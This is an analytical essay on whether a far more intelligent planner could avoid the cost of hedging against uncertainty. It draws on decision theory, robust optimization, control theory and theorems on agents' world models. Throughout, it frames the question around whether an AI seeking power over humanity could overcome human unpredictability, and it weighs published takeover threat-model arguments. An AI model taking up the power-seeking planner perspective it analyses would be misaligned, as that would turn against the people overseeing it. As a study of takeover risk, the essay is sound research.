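# Does greater intelligence shrink the cost of making plans robust?

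## What the robustness penalty is and why intelligence might remove it

A plan that has to work in many possible circumstances usually does worse than a plan built for the circumstances that arise. All-season tyres grip ice less well than winter tyres and hot asphalt less well than summer tyres. A factory that keeps spare parts in case a delivery is late pays for storage even in months when the delivery comes on time. A hedged plan is one that a planner chooses because it does acceptably across a range of circumstances, and a tuned plan is one optimized for a single expected set. The robustness penalty is how much worse a hedged plan does than the plan that would have been best for the circumstances that arise.

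People accept the penalty because they do not know what will happen. Writers on advanced AI disagree about whether a planner far more intelligent than any person would have to accept it too. Some think human unpredictability would weaken the plans of a machine that sought power over people. Others think such a machine would foresee most of what people do and adjust to the rest.

### A worked example

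Suppose that a plan's success depends on how a group of people responds to it, and that they will respond in one of two ways, A or B. The planner has three plans to choose from, with these payoffs:

| Plan | People respond in way A | People respond in way B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to A | 100 | 0 |
| Tuned to B | 0 | 100 |
| Hedged | 80 | 80 |

The numbers are arbitrary, and the units are whatever the planner cares about. If *p* is the probability of response A, the plan tuned to A yields 100*p* on average, which beats the hedged plan's 80 only if *p* is above 0.8. Likewise, the plan tuned to B beats the hedged plan only if *p* is below 0.2. The hedged plan is best anywhere in between, so even a planner who is 75% sure of response A should hedge.

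A planner with foreknowledge picks the right tuned plan every time and collects 100, so foreknowledge is worth 20 to a planner who would otherwise hedge. Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of perfect information, the most a planner should give up to learn the answer in advance. Foreknowledge is worth less to a planner who is already confident with good reason. At *p* = 0.95, the tuned plan yields 95 on average, so certainty adds only 5.

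The size of the penalty depends on which plans are available as well as on how well the planner can predict. If the hedged plan yielded 95 either way instead of 80, the penalty would be 5 and few planners would worry about it. If it yielded 40, nobody would hedge, because choosing between the tuned plans by coin toss yields 50 on average. A clever planner might therefore reduce the penalty by thinking of a better hedge, even without predicting anything better.

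### Ignorance and chance

A planner can be unsure about A and B for two reasons. Model uncertainty (technically, epistemic uncertainty) is ignorance of the rules or probabilities that govern a system, and learning can in principle reduce it. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty remains even when the planner knows the rules and probabilities.

Two planners can give the same odds but differ in how much they would gain from further study. Suppose one knows that the group will in effect toss a fair coin to choose between A and B. The other knows that the group is one of two equally likely types, one choosing A 90% of the time and the other choosing B 90% of the time, but can't tell which. Both planners put the chance of A at 50%, hedge, and get 80. Further study wouldn't help the first planner. If the second planner learned the group's type, it could switch to a plan tuned to that type and get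 90 on average, a gain of 10.

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate the two components with a standard identity, in which the total variance of a prediction equals the average variance that would remain if the model were known, plus the variance from not knowing which model is right. If we score response A as 1 and response B as 0, the total variance is 0.25 for both planners. All of it is irreducible for the planner facing the coin toss, while for the planner who does not know the group's type, 0.09 is irreducible and 0.16 is model uncertainty.

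The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less firm in practice than in the arithmetic, because what is chance to one observer may be a gap in knowledge to another. Haußmann and colleagues point out that a die roll is random only relative to a coarse model that ignores the die's exact motion, and that a rich enough model would make it predictable. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, count uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model. By that definition, a more capable modeller will class more of the world's uncertainty as epistemic.

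A recent case in cryptography shows that numbers that look random can turn out to be predictable. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts how a widely used American standard for digital signatures, adopted in 2000, came to rely on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. The seeds looked arbitrary to outsiders, and the favoured explanation was that an agency employee had produced them by scrambling a joke sentence, which nobody could recover. In October 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the real source in under 30 minutes, as Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that used the clock time as its starting point. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*,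 describes rewriting the procedure to check the result. Anyone who knows the generator and the starting time can now compute the seeds, which had looked random for a quarter of a century.

This example supports only a limited conclusion. The seeds were a fixed record of a past event, produced by a simple rule, and nobody has shown that a crowd or a cabinet follows a rule that short. By Valsorda's generous estimate, the choice of starting time and candidate left barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion possibilities, which a computer can search. Even so, nobody has found out why roughly half of the valid seeds that the procedure generates never appeared in any published standard.

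Some randomness would also remain however good the model. In standard quantum mechanics, physical law doesn't determine when a radioactive atom decays, and Haußmann and colleagues distinguish this from the randomness of the die. The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* raises the possibility that the universe only looks random to minds as limited as ours, and that a superior intelligence might uncover the hidden variables Einstein believed in. This is unlikely, because experiments on entangled particles have ruled out the local hidden variables he had in mind. A planner seldom needs to settle the physics, but it does need to know whether anything it could learn before it has to act would change the odds.

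### Two benchmarks

The size of the penalty depends on what the hedged plan is compared with. The informed benchmark is the best result a planner could achieve knowing the true rules and probabilities but not how chance events will turn out. The hindsight benchmark is the best result a planner could achieve knowing those outcomes too.

Suppose that the true odds are 60 to 40 in favour of response A. A planner who knows this can do no better than hedge, because the plan tuned to A pays only 60 on average. Against the informed benchmark, then, hedging costs nothing. Against the hindsight benchmark it costs 20, since someone who knew the response in advance would collect 100. The same calculation for other odds gives:

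| True chance of response A | Informed benchmark | Hindsight benchmark | Cost of hedging against the informed benchmark | Cost of hedging against the hindsight benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

The last column stays the same, but the amount of the 20 that a planner could recover by learning the true odds changes. It could recover none at 60% and half at 90%, where the other half is due to chance. Knowing the odds can recover the whole 20 only if people are perfectly predictable.

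Much of the disagreement about intelligence and robustness comes from switching between these two standards. The claim that even a superintelligence cannot foresee everything concerns the gap between the informed benchmark and the hindsight benchmark. It can be true alongside the claim that a superintelligence would make far fewer mistakes than people do, which concerns the gap between human planning and the informed benchmark. In a contest, the informed benchmark is usually more relevant, because the planner's rivals cannot predict chance events either.

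### The case that people are protected by being hard to predict

An AI system seeking power over humanity would have to deal with governments, firms, armies and crowds, and it could not be certain how any of them would respond. It would risk the zero in the table if it based its whole plan on one forecast, but hedging would give up part of the advantage it gained from its intelligence. In this report, "optimist" and "pessimist" refer to views about human prospects, so people who find this reassuring are optimists.

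Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, make a similar argument about elaborate strategy rather than hedging. They claim that superior information processing brings diminishing returns as plans reach further ahead. The error in a forecast grows with its horizon until the forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb, and past that point extra skill doesn't improve it. The problem is worse when many people interact over long periods. Strategies that rely on branching trees of moves and countermoves, which win at chess, therefore lose much of their value outside it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues for a similar limit on prediction using the mathematics of chaos.

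Long plans are very exposed to forecasting errors. Suppose a tuned plan yields 100 if ten human responses all go as forecast, and 0 otherwise. If the planner has a 90% chance of being right about each response, and its errors are independent, there is about a 35% chance that all ten forecasts will be right. To do better on average than a hedged plan that yields 80, the planner would need a nearly 98% chance of being right about each response.

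Barak and Edelman also offer some evidence from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average on cognitive ability, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. Barak and Edelman reason that if raw intelligence were the key to long-range strategy, the people who set strategy should come from the very top of the distribution, but these leaders do not.

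This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI, offers another explanation of the Swedish figures, which is that employers may trade off intelligence against other qualities leaders need, such as charisma. The figures also cover only the human range, while the question is about planners far outside it. Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI with long-term goals would probably have no significant advantage over people using narrower AI tools. AI Impacts finds this unlikely because people do badly at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. The AI's advantage may be smaller than one would expect, but the argument doesn't show that it is close to zero.

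### The pessimist reply

Pessimists can answer the argument from hedging directly. Set out as premises, their reply is short:

1. The robustness penalty comes from model uncertainty.
2. Intelligence reduces model uncertainty.
3. Replanning, which means revising a plan as observations arrive, corrects the errors that remain.

So as intelligence grows, the penalty shrinks toward nothing.

Premise 1 is false as stated. If the true odds are 60 to 40 and the planner knows them exactly, there is no model uncertainty, yet hedging still falls 20 short of the hindsight benchmark. The premise holds only against the informed benchmark, where every shortfall in expected payoff comes from something the planner did not know or failed to work out.

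Premise 2 is more secure, although "reduces" is much weaker than "removes". *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an online essay on the pessimist side, frames the issue as whether people have already found all the predictable structure in the world. Anyone who thinks they have must explain why human knowledge should stop growing now, and the record of human forecasting does not settle how much structure is left. The essay also makes a useful point against the optimists, which is that unpredictability cannot defeat planning altogether, because people carry out ambitious plans all the time.

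The argument depends on premise 3 more than it may seem to. Learning cannot remove chance, so replanning has to compensate for it if the penalty is to approach zero. Sometimes it can. In the example, the planner could start with the plan tuned to A, watch what people do, and switch to the plan tuned to B if necessary, losing 10 by switching. It would then get 100 if people respond in way A and 90 if they respond in way B. Both beat the hedged plan's 80, and the planner doesn't have to predict the response. But this result depends on how much switching loses. If it loses 60, the flexible plan yields 100 or 40, which averages 70 at even odds, so the planner should hedge instead. If the first move cannot be undone at all, the payoffs are those in the original table.

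### What chess can and cannot show

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone, compare such an AI to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Many pessimists find the analogy persuasive. It appears in the book's online supplement, under the question *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* No human opponent can predict Stockfish's moves, because that would require being at least as good at chess as Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, in the same way, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

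The analogy concerns people's ability to predict the machine, whereas the robustness penalty concerns the machine's ability to predict people. It still bears on the penalty because Stockfish can win without predicting which reply its opponent will choose. It looks for moves that hold up against every good reply, then calculates again after the opponent moves, so it hedges and replans on every turn. Hedging may be a disadvantage against a beginner, whom a simple trap might beat sooner, but Stockfish's margin is so large that this does not change who wins. The same could hold elsewhere. If a planner's hedged plan scores 80 and the best its rivals can manage is 60, the planner wins despite the penalty.

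Chess also suits this way of playing about as well as any contest could. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and chance plays no part. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a player's uncertainty comes from not having worked out what the rules imply, and better thinking reduces that kind of uncertainty. The players also take turns, so Stockfish always sees the reply before it commits to its next move. The analogy cannot settle whether human affairs are enough like chess, which is the point in dispute.

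Neil Chilson (2026), reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Reason* in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, argues that an AI trying to steer civilization would face "the same irreducible uncertainties that limit human planners". Yudkowsky and Soares accept that good prediction sometimes requires real-world experiments. Chilson replies that an AI running such experiments would meet other systems that also predict and steer, above all markets and societies. These would resist its efforts, so the AI would be in a game with many players rather than solving a problem alone. He also argues that some complex systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can accurately predict their behaviour faster than letting them run.

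The word "same" is too strong. Human planners face a great deal of model uncertainty as well as irreducible uncertainty, so a machine that faced only the irreducible part would still plan better than they do. Markets and societies constrain human planners as well. Computational irreducibility also differs from chance, because a computationally irreducible system can follow fixed and fully known rules, and a planner may not need to know its exact future to act well. The review asserts that markets and social dynamics are computationally irreducible, but it doesn't show that the irreducibility extends to the features a planner would care about.

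Chilson's point about other players is harder to answer. The worked example treats the chance of response A as a fixed number that the planner can discover, but people who foresee a plan may choose their response because of it. If they want the plan to fail and can tell which response it is tuned to, they will pick the other one, and either tuned plan will yield 0. The hedged plan will still yield 80, and with the plans in the table, the planner can't get more than that by modeling those people better.

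## How a better model lowers the penalty

If the pessimists' premises 1 and 2 are right, the penalty for hedging should shrink as a planner's model of the world improves. In some engineering problems it does, and researchers have worked out how fast. Most of their results measure losses against the informed benchmark, so they include only the losses due to ignorance, not those due to chance.

### Planning for the worst model on a list

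Robust optimization is a way to choose a plan without relying on a single forecast. The planner lists every model of the world it can't rule out, works out how badly each available plan would do under the model least favourable to that plan, and picks the plan whose worst case is best.

In the worked example, the plan tuned to response A scores 100 if people respond in way A and nothing otherwise, while the hedged plan always scores 80. Suppose the true chance of A is 90%, but the planner knows only that it lies between 50% and 95%. The tuned plan could then average as little as 50, so the planner hedges and gets 80, which is 10 short of the informed benchmark. If further study narrows the range to between 85% and 95%, the tuned plan's worst case rises to 85, so the planner switches to it and gets 90 on average. The penalty against the informed benchmark disappears even though the planner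 still doesn't know the exact odds, because it was enough to rule out the models under which hedging would have been better.

A shorter list helps only if it still includes the true chance of A. If that chance were 60% and the planner had wrongly excluded it, the tuned plan would average 60, which is 20 less than the hedge. An overconfident planner can therefore lose more than the penalty it was trying to avoid.

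Planning for the worst case can also be wasteful, because the worst model on the list is often one in which everything goes wrong at once. *The Price of Robustness* (2004), an operations research paper by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, addresses this by having the planner set a "budget of uncertainty", the number of uncertain quantities that the plan must withstand at their worst values simultaneously. A planner with a budget of zero trusts the forecast, while one whose budget covers every quantity has full protection. For budgets in between, Bertsimas and Sim derived an upper limit on the chance that the plan fails because more goes wrong than the budget allows.

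In one of their examples, a loader chooses cargo from 200 items of differing value, and the load may weigh at most 4,000 units. Each item has an expected weight between 20 and 29 units, but its true weight may be up to 10% higher or lower. If the loader trusts the expected weights, the load can be worth 5,592, but it is so close to the limit that it has roughly an even chance of being too heavy. Guarding against every item being at its heaviest reduces the value to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. Guarding against about 37 items being at their heaviest reduces it to 5,506, a loss of only 1.5%, and the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 0.57%.

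The penalty is this small because the method assumes that the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, so most of them cancel out. The loader knows nothing special about any single item but knows something about how the errors behave as a group. If one faulty scale had weighed all the items, the errors would all go the same way and the 0.57% figure would not hold. Similarly, a planner who forecasts human behaviour can hedge much more easily against people who decide separately than against people who all react to the same news.

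More accurate weights would also lower the penalty. Full protection against 10% errors in the weights leaves about 364 units of expected capacity unused, while full protection against 5% errors would leave about 190, roughly half as much.

### Trusting the estimate

The loader commits to a plan once. Control theory deals with planners who steer a system continually, and it offers more exact results on how the penalty depends on the accuracy of the model. Its standard test case is the linear quadratic regulator, in which the system changes from one step to the next according to the equation

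x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

Here x is the state of the system, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and u is the planner's input. The matrix A describes how the state would change without input, B describes the input's effect, and w is random noise. Each step has a cost that rises with the square of the state's distance from a target and the square of the effort spent. A planner who knows A and B can solve a standard equation for the best rule, which multiplies the current state by a fixed matrix to give the input. Even this rule has a running cost, because the noise keeps pushing the system off target. This running cost is the informed benchmark, and any cost above it is due to not knowing A and B.

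A planner who doesn't know A and B can estimate them from experiments. The simplest next step is to treat the estimates as exact and compute the best rule for them. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, and in this report's terms it produces a tuned plan.

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that fits a model to the data, estimates how far that model could be from the truth, and then looks for a controller that performs well across all the systems within that distance. The paper proves that if the error in the estimated parameters is small enough, the excess cost is at most proportional to it. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of experiments, so halving this bound on the excess cost takes four times as much data.

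Certainty equivalence has a better guarantee than the robust method once the estimates are good. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved that its excess cost is at most proportional to the square of the parameter error. If the estimates become ten times more accurate, this bound falls about a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for the robust method.

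The loss grows with the square of the model error because the cost is smooth and almost flat near its minimum. A small error in A and B moves the planner a proportionally small distance from the best rule, and a small step away from that rule in any direction raises the cost only in proportion to the step's square.

The penalty for hedging can also shrink. Dean and colleagues simulated a looser robust controller, designed to keep the system stable but not to optimize the worst-case cost, and it performed nearly ten times better than their main version. Mania and colleagues explain why. When the estimates are good enough, the stability requirement no longer rules anything out, so the method produces practically the same controller as certainty equivalence and hedging carries almost no penalty.

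This result strongly supports the pessimists' view because, within the range where it applies, the penalty falls faster than the planner's ignorance does.

### When a small error is still too large

These guarantees hold only if the error is below some threshold, which is much lower for certainty equivalence than for the robust method. Above the threshold, the controller may make the system unstable, so deviations grow instead of dying away and the loss has no limit.

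Dean and colleagues saw this happen in simulations of three linked quantities, each of which grows by about 1% per step if nobody intervenes. They repeated the whole process of estimation and design 100 times. With data from 60 short experiments, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilized the true system in only about 80 repetitions, though in those it often did better than the robust controllers. Users got no warning when it failed. The robust method does warn them, because its calculation has no solution when the uncertainty is too great. Some systems are too uncertain for any feedback law to stabilize.

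How small the error must be depends on the system, and for some systems it must be very small. By the late 1970s engineers knew that an optimal linear controller with exact knowledge of the state keeps the system stable even if its inputs have little more than half the effect that the model predicts. Most real controllers have to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and nobody had shown whether optimal controllers of this sort also have a guaranteed margin for such errors. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that they do not.

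Doyle's proof was a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one measurement. Adjusting its settings can make the safety margin arbitrarily small. With one choice of settings, the controller is optimal and stable if the model is exactly right, but it loses control if the input is one part in a million stronger than the model predicts. The margin shrinks as the designer penalizes control effort less or assumes that the noise driving the system is larger. Doyle suggested designing the controller as though the system had more noise than it really does, which gives up some performance under the assumed model to make the controller less fragile.

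Doyle showed that no single error tolerance works for every system. This doesn't contradict the later result by Mania and colleagues, whose squared-error guarantee also holds for noisy measurements, because the amount of error their guarantee tolerates depends on the system. The same error may be harmless in one system and ruinous in another, so a planner can't tell from its model's accuracy alone whether the model is good enough.

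*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) derives a test that a planner can apply to its own estimates to check whether the certainty-equivalent controller, which treats those estimates as exact, will stabilize the true system. The planner has to supply an upper bound on its own error, and the test is only as trustworthy as that bound. An intelligent planner could use the test to stop hedging as soon as it was safe, but it would need an accurate idea of how wrong its estimates might be.

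### What the good news assumes

The certainty-equivalence results assume that the true system is among the planner's candidate models, that it stays the same while the planner studies it, and that the planner can run the experiments without unacceptable losses. These assumptions are reasonable for a motor but much less safe for a government or a crowd.

*Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) studies a planner that models a new system as a mixture of basic patterns learned from related systems, when no mixture fits exactly. The patterns help at first, because the planner has fewer quantities to estimate and learns faster than it would from scratch. Once it has found the best available mixture, however, more data can't improve the model, and the planner keeps losing a roughly constant amount at every step.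 This loss is smaller if the patterns are closer to the truth, but the planner can eliminate it only by revising the patterns.

This should somewhat reassure pessimists, because a more intelligent planner should be better at revising its basic concepts. A planner with poor concepts would stay stuck even with unlimited data, unless it could think of better ones. But the theorem does not guarantee that a planner will find the right concepts or recognize that its present ones are wrong.

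If a system keeps changing at a steady rate, what a planner has learned about it keeps going out of date. Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems*, studied linear systems in which A and B vary over time. Earlier work had shown that a planner who knows these matrices as they change can shrink the gap between its average loss and that of the best fixed policy of a given type toward zero. Minasyan and colleagues proved that if the planner doesn't know them, no algorithm can do this against two standard types of policy unless the total amount of variation grows more slowly than time.

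The difficulty comes from the combination of change and ignorance. A planner who understood why the system was changing and could forecast the changes would be back in the easier case. In the theorem, the changes are also fixed in advance, regardless of what the planner does. People who change because someone is studying them are a harder case.

Even a simple system that never changes can take many experiments to learn. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) studies systems with fewer inputs than state variables, where the planner can influence some variables only through others. In the simplest example, the input acts on one variable, which acts on another through a link of unknown strength. To stabilize the second variable, the planner has to know whether the link is positive or negative. The weaker the link, the more observations this takes.

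Long chains of influence can require far more data. As a rough illustration, if each link halves the effect of an input, ten links leave about a thousandth of it, and detecting that against the noise takes about a million times as many observations. Tsiamis and colleagues proved that for some classes of system, the data needed to find a stabilizing controller grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that this can happen in systems as simple as integrators, in which each variable accumulates the one before it.

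The bound reflects how much information the data contain, so a cleverer method of analysis can't overcome it. But the bound doesn't apply to every system. Learning is much easier when the planner can influence most variables directly or through short chains. An AI that could influence a cabinet only by persuading advisers who persuade ministers might face a difficult learning problem, which it might avoid if it could talk to the ministers directly. A planner also doesn't always have to understand a whole system to control it.

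### The cost of learning while acting

So far the planner has experimented first and acted afterwards. A planner that must do both at once faces a conflict, because the actions that work best according to its current model are often poor experiments.

In the linear regulator, for example, if the planner always follows its current best rule, the input is always the same multiple of the state. The planner then can't tell from the data how much of what happened next was due to the input and how much would have happened anyway, so many different pairs of A and B fit the data equally well. To tell them apart, the planner has to depart from the rule, for instance by adding small random nudges to its inputs, and each nudge makes its control slightly worse.

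A calculation in Mania and colleagues shows how the two costs balance. Suppose that the planner acts for T steps and that its nudges have variance s. Leaving out constants:

- The nudges themselves cost about Ts in total.
- The data they produce reduce the squared error of the estimates to about 1/(Ts). Under certainty equivalence, the loss per step is proportional to the squared error, so over T steps the planner loses about 1/s.

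The total, Ts + 1/s, is smallest when s equals 1/√T, where it is about 2√T, or about 2,000 units over a million steps. If a method's loss is proportional to the error rather than to its square, the same calculation gives a total that grows as T to the power of two thirds and reaches roughly 19,000 units over a million steps.

Control theorists call the total excess cost "regret". Simchowitz and Foster proved that when A and B are both unknown, no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than the square root of time, a rate that random nudging already achieves. Their proof ruled out what others had conjectured, that smarter exploration might reduce regret to something close to the logarithm of time.

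If regret grows as √T, the average regret per step shrinks as 1/√T, so a planner that acts for a hundred times as many steps loses a tenth as much per step. Over a long enough series of similar decisions, the average loss from ignorance becomes negligible. But a planner that gets only a few attempts takes most of the losses from learning and gets little of the benefit, and an attempt to take power from humanity looks more like a few decisions than a million.

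The limit also depends on the planner being unable to tell in advance which of many similar systems it is facing. Lee and colleagues note that if the planner already knows either A or B, regret need grow only as a power of the logarithm of T, which is far slower. So a highly intelligent planner would gain more from needing fewer experiments than from designing better ones. It could draw on the records of past elections, negotiations and wars, in which people have in effect already run many of the experiments. How much those records would help depends on how closely the new situation resembles the old ones.

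### Whether capable agents must have accurate models

Premise 2 is that intelligence reduces model uncertainty. Related theorems concern what an agent must have learned if it already performs well. The idea goes back at least to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, which *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarizes as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it.

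Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a modern version. They considered an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as n steps. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best chance that any agent could have. They showed that anyone who can observe how such an agent chooses can work out the probabilities that govern its environment. If an action leads to some result with true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

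√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose the agent must repeat an action 100 times and say beforehand whether a certain result will occur at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely option. As k rises from 0 to 100, the value at which the agent changes its answer shows roughly how likely the result is. The agent's choices contain this information implicitly, even if nothing inside the agent looks like a model.

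For an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the formula gives an error of at most 7.5 percentage points for an event with a true probability of 50%. If the agent is equally good at goals of up to 10,001 steps, the maximum error falls to 0.75 percentage points. Competence over long horizons therefore requires an accurate model, but an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needn't have one.

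Pessimists can infer that a machine with superhuman long-range competence would also have an excellent model of its surroundings. But the theorem doesn't show that such competence is attainable in human affairs. If some part of the world is too hard to model accurately, no agent can be reliably competent at long tasks that depend on it. The theorem also defines competence relative to what is possible, so where outcomes depend largely on chance, an agent could meet the standard, know all the odds, and still fail most of the time.

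The theorem's assumptions resemble those behind the results on control. The environment has a finite number of states, its probabilities never change, and the agent sees everything. The agent can also get from any state to any other, so no mistake is irreversible. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, although the model one can recover from a randomizing agent is less accurate. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires competence only on average, not on every goal, and shows that agents with a partial view must keep something like a set of beliefs in memory.

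These theorems guarantee much less about rare events. For the same agent, which achieves 90% of the best success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the formula allows an error of nearly five in a thousand on an event whose true probability is one in a thousand. The agent might therefore treat the event as impossible or as several times more likely than it is. Nayebi makes the more general point that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent has learned distinctions its goals never test. An AI could become superb at forecasting markets, elections and court rulings, but that success wouldn't show that it knew how governments and armies would respond to a machine that tried to overpower them, because nothing it had done would have depended on the answer.

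## How far replanning can stand in for prediction

Premise 3 is that replanning corrects the errors a planner's model leaves behind. How much replanning can correct depends on how soon the planner sees what people have done and how much it can still change by then.

The standard form of replanning in engineering is receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control. Engineers use it to run industrial processes, building climate systems and robots. *Suboptimality Analysis of Receding-Horizon Quadratic Control With Unknown Linear Systems* (Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter, 2026) sets out the general scheme. The controller measures the state of the system, uses its model to find the best sequence of actions for the next N steps, and carries out only the first. Then it measures again and replans. A plan that ignored everything after step N might leave the system badly placed, so the controller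 also scores the state in which each plan would end. Chess programs such as Stockfish follow much the same cycle.

The controller still computes every plan from its model. Looking further ahead improves control if the model is exact, but if the model is wrong, each extra step also carries the error further. Shi and colleagues derived an upper limit on the resulting loss for linear systems with noise. In many cases this limit is lowest with a single step of look-ahead if the model is less accurate than the scoring of end states, and with indefinite look-ahead if the scoring is less accurate. A planner with a poor model but a good sense of which positions are strong may therefore do best to look one step ahead. This fits Barak and Edelman's point that rules of thumb catch up with calculation at long range, but it doesn't mean the planner will do badly.

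### What it costs to find out late

In the worked example, a tuned plan yields 100 or nothing, while the hedged plan always yields 80. Suppose these payoffs build up evenly over a period. A fraction *d* of the period passes before the planner sees the response and acts on it, and switching plans reduces the total payoff by *c*.

A planner that starts with the hedged plan earns at a rate of 80 for the fraction *d*, loses *c* when it switches, and then earns at a rate of 100. Its total loss against the hindsight benchmark of 100 is 20*d* + *c*. A planner that starts by guessing at even odds loses nothing if it guesses right. If it guesses wrong, it earns nothing until it switches, so it loses 100*d* + *c*. Its average loss is 50*d* + *c*/2.

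| *d* | *c* | Loss if the planner starts hedged | Average loss if it starts with a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |

Hedging for the whole period loses 20, so replanning helps in every row where the planner picks the better start. Both losses vanish as *d* and *c* approach zero, even though the planner never gets any better at predicting the response. Premise 3 is therefore right about this case. Replanning can recover losses due to chance, which no amount of study could do. (The informed benchmark rises as well, because the best plan for someone who knows only the odds now includes watching and switching.)

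Starting with the hedge is better than guessing only if *c* is below 60*d*, because the hedging planner always has to switch once, while the guessing planner switches only half the time. When news arrives quickly but changing course is expensive, it is better to commit to a guess and correct it if necessary. Fast replanning can therefore make hedging unnecessary as well as cheaper.

This calculation assumes that people respond once and stick to it. If they keep changing their response, a planner that follows them loses 100*d* + *c* each time. With the values in the last row, that is 2 per change, so after about ten changes hedging throughout would have been better. The planner therefore has to be fast compared with the people it is following.

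### Trading speed for foresight

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI who has argued that chaos does not severely limit what intelligence can do, claims that speed of control, quality of prediction and power of intervention can substitute for one another. A planner that reacts very fast can manage with poor predictions and weak interventions, while one that predicts well or intervenes forcefully can react more slowly.

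One of Branwen's examples is a robot from the Ishikawa laboratory in Japan that plays rock-paper-scissors. No theory of human psychology would give a player an edge over someone who chooses at random. The robot wins anyway, because its high-speed camera detects the shape the opponent's hand is forming early enough for the robot to form the winning shape. In effect, it has made *d* almost zero. It is also no longer playing the game as intended, because both players are supposed to commit at once.

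The worked example shows how the trade works. If a planner starts with a tuned plan and has a probability *p* of having picked the right one, its average loss is

(1 − *p*)(100*d* + *c*)

Better prediction shrinks the first factor. Speed reduces *d* in the second, and more power to intervene may reduce *c*. A planner that is wrong half the time but loses only 4 each time it is wrong does as well as one that is wrong 10% of the time and loses 20 each time, because both lose 2 per plan on average.

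At the extremes, replanning and prediction can't substitute for each other. If the first move is irreversible, a wrong guess loses the full 100 and only better prediction helps. If people really do toss a coin, *p* can't rise above 50% and only speed and power help. Branwen's claim is a sound rule of thumb for situations in between, but whether a planner can become fast enough to make up for what it can't foresee depends on the case.

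Economists have studied a version of this trade in which the planner adjusts gradually. In the model that Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, analyse, some setting would be best in each period, such as the level of output that suits the current price. The planner's loss in each period has two parts:

- half the square of the distance between its setting and the best one
- α/2 times the square of any change that it makes to its setting.

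The parameter α sets the size of the penalty for adjustment. The penalty rises with the square of the change, so one large jump is penalised more than several small steps that add up to the same distance. This favours planners who foresee changes. Each period, the planner receives new forecasts for all later periods, and their accuracy can vary with how far ahead those periods are.

If adjustment costs nothing, the planner can choose whatever setting looks best each period, and accurate short-range forecasts remove the need for long-range ones. If adjustment is costly, the best rule is a weighted average of the existing setting and forecasts of the best setting in the current and later periods. Millner and Heyen describe an adjustment cost of α = 3 as fairly large, because the planner then adjusts to less than a tenth of the variability in the best setting. At that cost, with payoffs discounted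 by 5% per period, their formula puts 58% of the weight on the existing setting, 19% on the forecast for the current period, 11% on the forecast for the next, and less than 0.05% on the forecast for ten periods ahead.

Millner and Heyen then gave the planner a limited amount of forecast accuracy to divide among time ranges. The best division put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little beyond ten, even when adjustment was very costly and the distant future was very uncertain. Long-range accuracy mattered less because distant periods eventually draw near, and the planner can then use a good short-range forecast to correct earlier errors. An analysis that ignored the arrival of new forecasts would often have favoured the long range, because the planner knows least about it.

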